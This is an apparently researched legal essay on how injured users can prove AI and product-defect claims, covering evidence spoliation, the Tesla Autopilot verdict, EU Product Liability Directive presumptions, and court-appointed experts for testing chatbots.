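Suppose the developer in the chatbot case no longer has its safeguard tests. If it deleted them on a routine schedule before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, it broke no duty. If an engineer deleted them to free up storage after the suit began, the claimant can ask for measures that repair the damage. The jury could presume that the tests showed the safeguard working well only if the developer deleted them to keep them from the claimant. The claimant would have to prove that intent, mostly from the developer's own messages and logs. The parties can also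 dispute what caused a loss, as they did when the newspapers suing OpenAI lost their search results.

Courts have more freedom when a party has the evidence and disobeys an order to produce it. Under Rule 37(b), the judge may treat the disputed facts as established or bar the party from contesting them. If a developer defied an order to produce its safeguard tests, the judge could tell the jury to accept that the safeguard would have worked. But the claimant has to win the order first, which is difficult.

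Neither rule helps much if the developer never ran the tests. Idaho had no accuracy tests of its care-budget tool, and a company that expects lawsuits may decide it is safer not to look for problems.

### The missing crash file in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had reached down for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing nearby, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla.

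The claimants wanted the car's detailed electronic data from the seconds before the crash. Tesla said that it did not have the data. The claimants had access to the car's Autopilot computer and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly to examine a copy of its memory chip's contents. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the hacker found the data. The car had sent it to Tesla within minutes of the crash, and the company later acknowledged in court that its servers had held it all along. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately.

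The recovered file helped the claimants' experts reconstruct what the car had detected and how Autopilot had responded. Tesla maintained that McGee alone was to blame. Marquette Law School's faculty blog noted in 2025 that a similar argument had succeeded in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. But Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, and Judge Beth Bloom let the most important defect claims go to a jury.

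In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the claimants' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside. According to Electrek (2026), the company argued that the verdict defied Florida law and common sense, and that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

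Tesla indicated it would appeal. It also says the parties agreed before trial to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. If the cap applies to Tesla's $43 million share, the total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million.

Rule 37(e) would have been a poor fit for this dispute even if the claimants had proved bad intent, because the file was never really lost. The claimants got it because a copy had survived on hardware outside Tesla's control and they could pay someone with the rare skills needed to read it. They could then show the jury the data, which is usually more persuasive than an instruction to infer what missing data contained. We cannot tell from the verdict how much the data, or Tesla's failure to produce it earlier, influenced the jurors.

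### Models that nobody can run any more

An injured chatbot user may have a transcript but has no chip to examine, because the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer may also have replaced the model several times before the case reaches an expert.

A later version of an AI system is a poor substitute for a retired one, and retraining the old one from its recipe would be expensive and might not reproduce the fault. Logs from when the retired version was in use are more useful. Cen and colleagues argue that different kinds of access can partly replace one another. Enough logs could show how often the retired version failed, but not what it would have done with a safeguard that the developer never switched on.

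To test that directly, an expert would need the complete system, including the model's weights, its standing instructions, the filters around it, the settings that control how randomly it picks words, and anything it had stored about the user. Even then, the model might not repeat the harmful reply on the first attempt, so the expert would run the same conversation many times. If 10,000 runs each way produced 300 harmful replies without the safeguard and 100 with it, the expert could say that the safeguard removes two-thirds of them in that conversation. This would still be an approximation, because a real user might have answered a gentler reply differently, which would have changed the rest of the conversation.

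Storing a model's weights is cheap, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping the old software and suitable chips in working order costs more, and every stored copy needs protection from theft. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research and the possible interests of the models themselves, but the preserved weights could also help future litigants if the instructions and filters used with the models are kept too.

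American law does not generally require a developer to keep an old version of a model in case somebody sues. The duty under Rule 37(e) begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, and a user may be injured months before complaining. A company that already faces several suits over one model would find it harder to say it did not expect another. Judges could remove much of the doubt by ordering the developer, at the start of a case, to preserve the whole system as well as its documents.

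### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Sometimes an accident is enough evidence of negligence by itself. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man walking past. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the English court held that barrels do not fall out of warehouses without some negligence, and that the owner should explain. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

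American courts traditionally allow negligence to be inferred from an accident only if the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, its cause was under the defendant's exclusive control, and the claimant did not bring it about. In most states the jury may then draw that inference but does not have to.

The Supreme Court of California extended the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) because the defendants held all the evidence. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of the doctors and nurses was responsible. The court allowed an inference of negligence against everyone who had been in charge of him, so that they would have to explain what happened. An injured chatbot user could argue that a developer is in the same position as those doctors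 and nurses.

The difficulty is that even carefully designed chatbots sometimes produce terrible replies. In the invented example, the chatbot causes 30 serious harms a year without the safeguard and 10 with it. A single harm is therefore three times as likely to come from a careless developer as from a careful one of the same size:

$$\frac{P(\text{careless}\mid\text{harm})}{P(\text{careful}\mid\text{harm})}=\frac{30}{10}\times\frac{P(\text{careless})}{P(\text{careful})}$$

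If half of comparable developers leave out the safeguard, the probability that this one was careless rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If only one in five leaves it out, the probability rises from 20 to 43 per cent, which is not enough to win a civil case. Both results depend on the figures of 30 and 10, which someone has to obtain by testing.

The doctrine would work better for failures that a competent design should almost never allow, such as a chatbot that gives self-harm instructions to a child who asked for homework help. Exclusive control could also be disputed. The developer controls the model, but the user writes the prompts, and many chatbots run on one company's model with another company's instructions.

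### Making the manufacturer justify its design

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California reversed a verdict for the manufacturer of a high-lift loader and shifted part of the burden of proof to manufacturers. Under the court's risk-benefit test, a claimant first has to show that the product's design caused the injury. The manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The court specified that this burden is one of persuasion, so producing some favourable evidence is not enough, and the manufacturer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced at the end of the trial.

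The court relied on both the manufacturer's greater knowledge and the purpose of product liability law, which was meant to spare injured people some of the burdens of proving negligence. The Supreme Court of Alaska adopted the same approach in *Caterpillar Tractor Co v. Beck* (1979), but most states leave the burden of proof with the claimant.

In the chatbot case, the shift could decide the outcome, because the developer would now be the one who needs the figure for how well the safeguard works. Missing test results would hurt the developer whether it destroyed them, lost them or never ran the tests, so nobody would have to prove intent.

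The claimant still has to show causation, however, and this may require some of the same evidence. If the safeguard would have cut each user's yearly risk from 3 to 1 in 10 million, it would have prevented two of every three harms. Without more information about the individual case, there is a 67 per cent chance that it would have prevented this one:

$$\frac{p_0-p_1}{p_0}=\frac{3-1}{3}\approx 0.67$$

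If the safeguard had cut the risk only to 1.6 in 10 million, the chance would be 47 per cent, and the claimant would fall just short.

California's courts have sometimes accepted much simpler proof. In *Campbell v. General Motors Corp* (1982), the bus passenger's testimony that she had reached for a grab bar and found none was enough to take the question of causation to a jury. A transcript in which a chatbot gives instructions that the user then follows is similar evidence. Causation is harder to infer from weeks of sympathetic but unhelpful replies, especially if the user was already ill.

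### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems accessed through the cloud, and the developer as its manufacturer. OpenAI's argument in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product would therefore be much harder to make in the EU. A developer might still argue that a chatbot's reply is "information", which the directive's preamble excludes. The claimant would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the reply.

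Only individuals can claim under the Directive, although others may sue on their behalf. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as property damage and the loss of data not used professionally. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves, so the job applicants suing Workday could not use the Directive for their discrimination claims.

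A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness. A European court could therefore hold a chatbot defective without deciding whether its developer behaved reasonably, although much of the evidence would be the same.

Article 9 lets a claimant who has already gone to court ask for relevant evidence that the defendant has. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim as a whole plausible. This is easier than showing why one piece of evidence in particular is needed, which Martell Chubbs failed to do when he sought TrueAllele's code. A transcript and medical records might be enough.

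The judge must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees documents or attends hearings. The judge can also order the defendant to present evidence in an understandable form. Under the preamble, disclosure includes new documents that the defendant makes by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A developer might have to turn scattered test results into a table, but the wording does not obviously require it to run new tests. Developers can also request evidence if they show that they need it for their defence, so a claimant might have to hand over other conversations or medical history.

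National laws will differ. Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order such new documents, while Finland's covers only existing evidence and rules out fines (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. Workday's attempt to withhold audits that its in-house lawyers had directed might therefore fail in those countries.

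Article 10 keeps the usual rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then lists situations in which the court must presume part of the claimant's case.

| Situation | What the claimant has to establish | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence withheld | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
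| Safety rule broken | The product breaches a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| Obvious malfunction | A clear malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| Typical damage | The product is defective, and such defects typically cause such damage | Causation |
| Excessive difficulty | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or the causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

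The presumption for withheld evidence does not depend on intent, which makes it much stronger than an adverse inference under Rule 37(e). But it may not cover deleted models, because Article 9 applies to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a developer that erased a version years ago could say it has nothing to disclose. The claimant might then turn to a different presumption, for example by showing that the product breaches a safety rule because it lacks logging equipment required by law. The EU AI Act separately requires documentation for some systems.

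The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A chatbot that suddenly urged a user to self-harm might qualify, but one that slowly reinforced a user's despair probably would not.

The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult is likely to be the most important one for AI. Judges decide case by case whether proof is too difficult, considering the complexity of the product, the technology, the data and the causal link. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists, but does not have to prove it or explain the system's particular characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish.

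The claimant also has to show that the defect, or the causal link, is *likely*. According to the preamble, national law often requires a high degree of probability, so "likely" could be a much easier standard in those countries. It may change little in Ireland, where claimants already have to show only that something is more probable than not. The claimant still needs some evidence, which might come from the disclosed records, similar incidents or independent tests of the chatbot. Finland's and Sweden's drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

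The developer can challenge a presumption in two ways. It can deny that the conditions are met, for instance by showing that the disclosed tests are clear enough for an ordinary expert to use. It can also accept that the presumption applies and disprove the presumed fact. In the chatbot case, it might produce test results showing that harmful replies were extremely rare, or rerun the conversation to show that the safeguard would have made no difference. If a breach of a safety rule triggered the presumption, the developer could show that the breach did not affect how the chatbot behaved.

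A developer that fails to rebut the presumption may still have a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Finland plans to keep excluding this defence. Developers also cannot use the usual defence that a defect arose after release if it came from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control.

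Because developers can offer a rebuttal, they have a reason to keep old versions of their models. A claim can arise up to ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, and a substantial modification starts a new period. A developer that has deleted the model may be unable to rerun the conversation in its own defence.

### Which countries are ready

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve others had drafts, and seven had taken early steps. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

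Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria had finished consulting on a draft, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant cannot simply enforce the Directive against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

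Products already on the market remain under the 1985 rules. This may matter less for a chatbot that changes every few months, because the Directive treats a substantial update as a new release. A major new model introduced in 2027 would probably come under the new law even if the service kept its name.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants who allege discrimination or careless conduct therefore depend mostly on national rules of proof.

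Some politicians want to revive AI liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the parliament's centrist parties disagree about reviving such rules.

### Do presumptions punish careful developers?

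The main objection is that presumptions may make a developer pay because its product is complicated, even if the product is sound. Machine learning is hard to explain, so almost any claimant could plead excessive difficulty in proving their case. Supporters reply that a careful developer has the records to defend itself, and that somebody has to bear the loss when the facts are uncertain.

Suppose, in the invented example, that everyone who suffers a serious harm sues and each successful claimant receives $5 million. A careful developer spends $4 million a year on the safeguard and has 10 serious harms, while a careless one spends nothing and has 30. The table shows each developer's yearly cost, assuming that the careless developer can never rebut the presumption.

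| Rule | Careful developer | Careless developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No presumption, and claimants cannot get the records | $4 million | $0 |
| Presumption that the careful developer always rebuts | $4 million | $150 million |
| Presumption that it rebuts four times in five | $14 million | $150 million |
| Presumption that it can never rebut | $54 million | $150 million |

Without a presumption, the careless developer saves money by leaving out a safeguard that would prevent 20 serious harms a year. Any of the presumptions reverses that incentive. But if rebuttal never works, the careful developer pays $50 million a year for harms that its reasonable precautions could not prevent. It would pass some of that cost on to users and might withdraw a useful product. The case for presumptions therefore depends heavily on how often honest rebuttals succeed.

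Developers should be able to rebut a presumption of defect more often than a presumption of causation. To rebut a presumption of defect, a developer mainly needs evidence it should have, such as tests and logs that show how rarely the chatbot fails and how its versions compare. It is much harder to prove that a particular conversation did not contribute to a particular person's self-harm, because nobody fully understands why the model produced those words or knows what the person would have done otherwise. Since the evidence needed to rebut a presumption of causation may not exist, judges should be slower to apply one unless something in the conversation points clearly to a connection.

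Small developers can also object that record-keeping favors large companies. Dickinson argues that rules written for particular technologies tend to entrench large companies, because those companies can shape the rules. The Directive is broader, covering drugs and kettles as well as software, but record-keeping could have a similar effect. If proper testing and storage cost $1 million a year, a service with 100 million users pays one cent per user and a service with 10,000 users pays $100. Courts could reduce this disadvantage by expecting less elaborate records from smaller companies, but a small company's chatbot can injure someone just as badly as a large company's.

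On balance, the reply is stronger than the objection where a developer has withheld evidence or skipped an obvious test, because the developer could have avoided the presumption fairly easily. The objection has more force where the developer has disclosed everything and the cause is still unclear. The Directive partly allows for this by requiring the claimant to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. If a judge applied that requirement loosely, the presumption would come close to automatic liability.

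Judges will also have to assess the rebuttals. A developer may respond to a presumption with thousands of test results and an employee who can explain them. A claimant without a comparable expert will struggle to show that the tests used the wrong version of the system or left out the most dangerous conversations.

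## Can a court appoint its own expert?

A judge who cannot tell which side's expert is right can appoint a neutral one. Federal judges in the United States have long had this power, and in the 1990s two of them used it in lawsuits over silicone breast implants. A neutral expert could also help in AI cases, especially when claimants cannot afford to hire their own. But judges seldom appoint experts, and a neutral expert would need much the same access to the developer's system as a claimant's expert would.

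### How judges screen the parties' experts

In an American civil case, each side normally finds and pays its own experts. The other side's lawyers cross-examine them, and the jury decides whom to believe. Before the experts testify, the judge decides whether the jury should hear them. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about a morning-sickness drug and birth defects, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to keep out unreliable scientific testimony. Judges can consider whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and how widely specialists accept it.

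Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that offers an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case.

An expert who has never seen the system will struggle to meet that standard. Suppose the claimant's expert in the chatbot case has only the transcript and the public version of the chatbot. The expert tries 200 similar conversations, gets six harmful replies and concludes that the missing safeguard would have prevented the injury. The developer's lawyers can answer that the public version is newer than the one the claimant used, and that the expert doesn't know which filters were running and never tested the safeguard. The judge could exclude the opinion without deciding that it was wrong.

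The Supreme Court extended *Daubert* to engineers and other technical experts in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a burst tyre. The claimants' expert formed his first opinion from photographs and didn't inspect the tyre until the morning of his deposition (pretrial questioning under oath). The Court upheld the judge's decision to exclude him, mainly because it doubted his method of telling a defective tyre from a misused one. He was able to inspect the tyre, but an expert assessing an AI design may not have access to the equivalent evidence if the developer holds it.

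Excluding the plaintiffs' experts can end thousands of claims at once, as it did in the federal litigation over the heartburn drug Zantac. Exclusion is especially harsh when the defendant controls the data the expert lacks. An expert who is denied access, as Martell Chubbs's was, risks exclusion for knowing too little. Judges can avoid this by settling disputes over access before they rule on whether an expert is reliable.

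### Experts, advisers and special masters

Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert witness, at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. The expert must agree to serve and must report any findings to both sides. The judge must explain the expert's duties in writing or at a conference that the parties can attend, and each side can question the expert before trial and again in court (Reisinger, 1998, *Court-Appointed Expert Panels*).

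A technical adviser works more like a law clerk with specialist knowledge, explaining the subject to the judge but giving no evidence. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court approved a judge's use of an economist to help calculate damages in a medical malpractice case, even though the judge had not told the parties beforehand. The court held that the parties had no right to cross-examine an adviser who was not a source of evidence, but it expected such appointments to be extremely rare.

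A special master takes over part of the judge's work, such as deciding which documents a company must produce. In *Waymo v. Uber*, a 2017 dispute over trade secrets in self-driving cars, Judge William Alsup appointed a lawyer, John Cooper, as special master.

| | Court-appointed expert | Technical adviser | Special master |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Rule 706 of the evidence rules | The judge's inherent power | Rule 53 of the civil procedure rules |
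| Who chooses | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | The judge | The judge, after hearing from the parties |
| Who usually pays | The parties, in shares the judge sets | The parties | The parties, or a fund in the case |
| Gives testimony | Often | No | Rarely; makes reports or orders |
| How the parties can respond | Deposition and cross-examination | Only as the judge allows | Objections to the judge |

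The choice between a Rule 706 expert and an adviser matters to a claimant who lacks evidence. If the expert measures how well a safeguard works, the claimant can use the result at trial. An adviser can help the judge understand the developer's tests but cannot supply a measurement the claimant lacks.

Judges have used Rule 706 in software cases. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a copyright case from the early 1990s, the trial judge appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to help him compare two companies' programs. Computer Associates argued on appeal that the judge had relied on Davis too heavily. The appeals court disagreed, finding that the judge had used Davis's explanations but made the decision himself.

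### Why judges rarely appoint experts

The most thorough study of the practice, *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), is more than 30 years old. Cecil and Willging conducted it for the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. They sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges. Of the 431 who replied, only 86 had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and 45 of those had done so just once. Cecil and Willging then interviewed 68 of the 86 by telephone, as well as some judges who had never used the rule.

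Of the judges who answered the question, 87 per cent thought a court-appointed expert could help in at least some cases. The researchers also asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, and allowed them to give several reasons. Fifty said that few cases called for such an unusual step. Thirty-nine cited respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties gather the evidence and the judge stays out of the contest. Fewer mentioned trouble finding a neutral expert (14), trouble paying one (14), trouble recognising the need in time (13) or not knowing about the procedure (11).

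Of 66 judges who had appointed an expert, only six said it was hard to find someone neutral. That figure probably understates the difficulty in AI cases, partly because it leaves out judges who searched and gave up. In 29 of the 66 appointments, judges also relied on personal or professional contacts, and some appointed friends or former law clerks. A judge's contacts are much less likely to include someone who can test a large language model.

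### The breast implant panels

By the mid-1990s, many thousands of women were suing the makers of silicone gel breast implants. Many claimed that the silicone had caused diseases of the immune system or connective tissue. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) compares how two federal judges sought neutral advice on whether silicone caused these diseases.

Judge Robert Jones in Oregon had about 70 cases and 25 motions to exclude the claimants' experts. He decided to appoint technical advisers to help him rule on the motions. His cousin, a prominent biochemist, ran the search and began with about 75 names. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists had ruled themselves out by endorsing a newspaper article that said implants did not cause connective tissue disease. No local toxicologist was able or willing to serve. Judge Jones eventually appointed an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist,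 an immunologist and a biochemist.

Judge Jones asked the four advisers five questions about the claimants' experts. These included whether the experts' data were reliable, whether their methods and data supported their conclusions, and what other evidence could show causation if studies of patients were missing or inconclusive. After the claimants objected to the informal procedure, he put the questions in writing, kept his communications with the advisers on the record and let lawyers question them briefly. Three of the four found little scientific support for the claimants' experts. The epidemiologist thought that the claimants' epidemiologists had generally used accepted methods, but Judge Jones excluded their testimony on other grounds.

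One ground was that none of the 16 studies they relied on showed a high enough *relative risk*, which is how many times as common a disease is among people exposed to something as among people who were not. The claimants needed a relative risk above 2 to show that implants had more probably than not caused their illnesses. The arithmetic is the same as in the chatbot case, where a tripled risk gave a 67 per cent chance.

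Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama was managing the pre-trial stage of about 27,000 federal cases. He appointed a panel of four scientists under Rule 706 because he wanted testimony that juries around the country could hear. The claimants had asked for the panel, and one of their lawyers called it "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive". They feared that judges elsewhere would use local panels to end their cases before trial.

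A six-member committee spoke to hundreds of scientists over six months. It looked for people who knew the relevant science but had never studied implants or taken a public position on them, and it required candidates to sign a form declaring no conflicts of interest. One candidate had said by telephone that he had no conflicts, but refused to sign after revealing that a manufacturer had paid him a five-figure sum to testify six months earlier. All four scientists who eventually served had at first declined.

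Judge Pointer asked the panel whether the scientific literature gave a basis for concluding that implants caused the diseases, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with its answer. The parties sent the panel more than 2,000 documents. In November 1998 the panel reported that it had found no association between implants and connective tissue disease. The Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, published consistent findings the following year.

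| | Judge Jones's advisers | Judge Pointer's panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Main task | Help the judge rule on the claimants' experts | Produce testimony for trials nationwide |
| Time | About 4 months | 3 years |
| Cost of the experts and their selection | About $76,000 | About $940,000 |
| Other costs | | About $1.2 million for the panel's lawyers and $165,000 for video editing |
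| Total cost per case | About $1,100 | About $84 |

Judge Pointer's panel cost much more in total but far less per case. More than half the money paid for lawyers who advised the scientists and represented them during questioning. The videotaped testimony was supposed to be the panel's main product, but editors were still working on it in March 2001, after most of the cases had settled. The written report mattered more. Hooper and colleagues found that the report had apparently reduced the value of claims for systemic disease, and judges cited it when they excluded claimants' experts. The Oregon cases also settled, so no appeals court reviewed Judge Jones's ruling.

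Critics said that such a panel is limited by the quality of the research it reads. California Healthline's *Silicone Implants* quoted Diana Zuckerman of the Institute for Women's Policy Research, who accepted that the published studies showed no evidence of illness but said this was "a little bit of the story". *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* objects more broadly that appointing special experts does not account for the circumstances in which people produce scientific evidence.

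That objection is stronger for AI. The implant panel had a substantial published literature to review, but a panel studying one company's chatbot might find few studies of the version at issue, many of them by the company. Reviewing those studies would repeat the problem that the New Jersey judges found with TrueAllele. An expert in an AI case should therefore expect to run tests as well as review existing studies.

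### When the claimant cannot pay

Steve Stevenson was injured at a printing company when a ladder he was moving caught on a cable attached to a printing press. He sued the manufacturer, arguing that the cable's position made the design defective. Stevenson could not afford an engineer, so his volunteer lawyer, recruited by the court, twice asked the judge to appoint a neutral engineer and make the manufacturer pay. The judge refused both times and later dismissed the case, partly because Stevenson had no expert.

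The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the decision in *Steve Stevenson v. Windmoeller & Hoelscher Corp* (2022). Judge Rovner explained that a Rule 706 expert is there to help the court. Stevenson had not shown that the trial judge had trouble understanding the case, and he admitted that nobody could know whether a neutral engineer would have supported him. He could also have asked for money from a court fund to hire his own expert.

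The ruling does not stop judges from helping claimants in Stevenson's position. Rovner accepted that a judge may appoint an expert when only one side has offered one, or neither has. Cecil and Willging found that 13 of the 45 judges who had made a single appointment did so because a party had failed to present expert testimony, usually for lack of money. One judge appointed an expert for a poor family who said toxic chemicals had made them ill, and the manufacturer agreed to pay. The judge made the appointment partly because losing would also have barred the children from suing later.

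A judge can order the richer party to pay the whole fee in advance and decide at the end who should ultimately pay it, but many judges in the 1993 study were unwilling to do so. An injured chatbot user should therefore explain why the *court* needs the expert, for example because the developer tested a different version of the model and the judge cannot tell whether the difference matters. A request for help proving the claim is likely to fail for the same reason Stevenson's did.

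### Finding a neutral AI expert

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), which the Federal Judicial Center distributes to federal judges, includes new guides to computer science and AI. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) tells judges that they need to know what to ask but do not need to be programmers. It also advises courts to examine each AI system and how people use it, rather than simply rely on earlier cases. This advice could help a judge write an expert's instructions, but no general guide can establish how often a particular company's safeguard fails.

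The people best able to judge an AI design often have ties to the industry. Some work for developers, and others used to and still own shares. University researchers may have grants or free computing credits from a developer, or students who hope to work for one. Someone with ties to a rival company also has an interest in the result. Judge Pointer's committee had this problem with toxicologists, many of whom had worked for the implant manufacturers. Its form asked about candidates' households and university departments as well as their own interests. Equally strict screening might exclude most members of a large computer science department.

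Even that screening did not prevent a dispute. One panel member had asked implant manufacturers to support a conference on another subject, and had disclosed $5,000 from one company but not $500 from another. The same panel member also received $750 for attending a half-day conference. A statistician who helped with the work had not been screened and had research funding from a manufacturer's foreign subsidiary. Shortly before the panel was due to testify, the claimants asked Judge Pointer to remove the panel member and withdraw the whole report.

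Judge Pointer refused. He found that the scientist's work was unbiased and that his own instructions had been unclear. He also said that banning all contact with the companies would have ruled out many of the best-qualified academics. But he let the claimants' lawyers question the scientist at length about the payments.

A similar compromise would make sense for AI. The judge could rule out anyone who owns shares in the developer or a direct competitor, works or consults for either, or is discussing a job with either. Candidates could disclose smaller ties, such as an old grant or credits that any academic could have obtained, and the lawyers could ask about them. The same rules should cover the experts' assistants, and experts should have to report any new ties, since a company might offer one of them a job during the case.

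Courts should treat an expert's public opinions similarly. Hundreds of AI researchers signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it should not disqualify anyone, because the statement has little bearing on whether a particular chatbot needed a self-harm filter. A court should probably disqualify an expert who has publicly called that chatbot defective.

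The court may not need a leading AI researcher for every part of the job. A statistician from another field could design the sample and calculate the uncertainty, and a psychiatrist could judge which replies were dangerous. Only the person who runs the model and checks its configuration needs much experience with AI systems. Hooper and colleagues suggest that one expert in a key discipline could be enough in many cases, which would save money and leave fewer people to screen.

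### Access and computing power

A neutral expert would need to run the version of the AI that caused the harm, with and without the safeguard. The developer may be more willing to share that version with an expert who answers to the judge than with one its opponent has hired. The expert would also need the developer's test records to check whether the company had already found the same problem.

The computing cost depends mostly on how rare the failure is. Suppose the expert runs each of 500 conversations 200 times with the safeguard and 200 times without it, for a total of 200,000 runs. If each run uses 20,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) and a million tokens cost $10, the computing bill is $40,000. A person who spent one minute on each result would need more than 3,300 hours to read them all. The expert would therefore probably sort the replies with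 another model, which should not come from the defendant, and check a sample by hand.

Rare failures cost more to find. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs with probability *p*, an expert needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

runs. For a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, that means three million runs, or $600,000 at the same price. Measuring how much a safeguard reduces such a failure would take many times more, because a single failure is not enough for a comparison. The expert could save money by concentrating on the kinds of conversation most likely to go wrong, then using logs to estimate how common they are. Testing a different *training* method would usually be much more expensive, because the expert would have to retrain the model or at least part of it.

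An expert does not have to run every test personally. In one case that Cecil and Willging describe, parents and officials were fighting over a planned school for disabled children whose site might have been on an earthquake fault. The defendants had refused to allow tests that could have settled the question. After the trial ended, the judge reopened it and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, and they ruled out the danger. A judge could likewise order a developer to run an expert's tests on its own computers while the expert watched. This would keep the model's weights on the company's premises. However, the expert should keep the test conversations secret until the last moment so that nobody can adjust the system to pass.

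### Does the expert replace the jury?

The usual objection to court-appointed experts is that jurors will simply do what they say. Some evidence supports this. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the disputed issue had been resolved consistently with the expert's advice, and 51 of 58 said it had. In one case, a court-appointed doctor examined a large number of workers who blamed their employer for their injuries. The jury followed the doctor's findings on every worker, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the employer.

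Agreement does not prove influence, though. If an expert is right 90 per cent of the time, and jurors would be right 80 per cent of the time on their own, they will agree in 74 per cent of cases even if the jurors never hear the expert:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

But judges tend to appoint experts when the other evidence is weak or evenly balanced. If jurors in those cases would otherwise be right only half the time, they would agree only half the time with an expert who did not influence them. An agreement rate of 88 per cent suggests that the experts affected many results. That may be desirable, since a judge appoints an expert to supply something the parties' evidence lacks. Twenty-one of the 51 judges said that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or even the main one. In a 1991 laboratory study by Nancy Brekke and colleagues, mock jurors gave court-appointed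 experts no more weight than experts hired by one side.

Rule 706's safeguards are useful but uneven in practice. More than half of the judges who answered had spoken to their expert without the parties present, although about half of the judges kept such conversations to practical matters. None of the judges described a cross-examination that had troubled the expert. Lawyers need technical help to ask good questions, so a claimant with no expert may be unable to use the right to cross-examine. Funding even a few days of a consultant's time would make that right much more useful.

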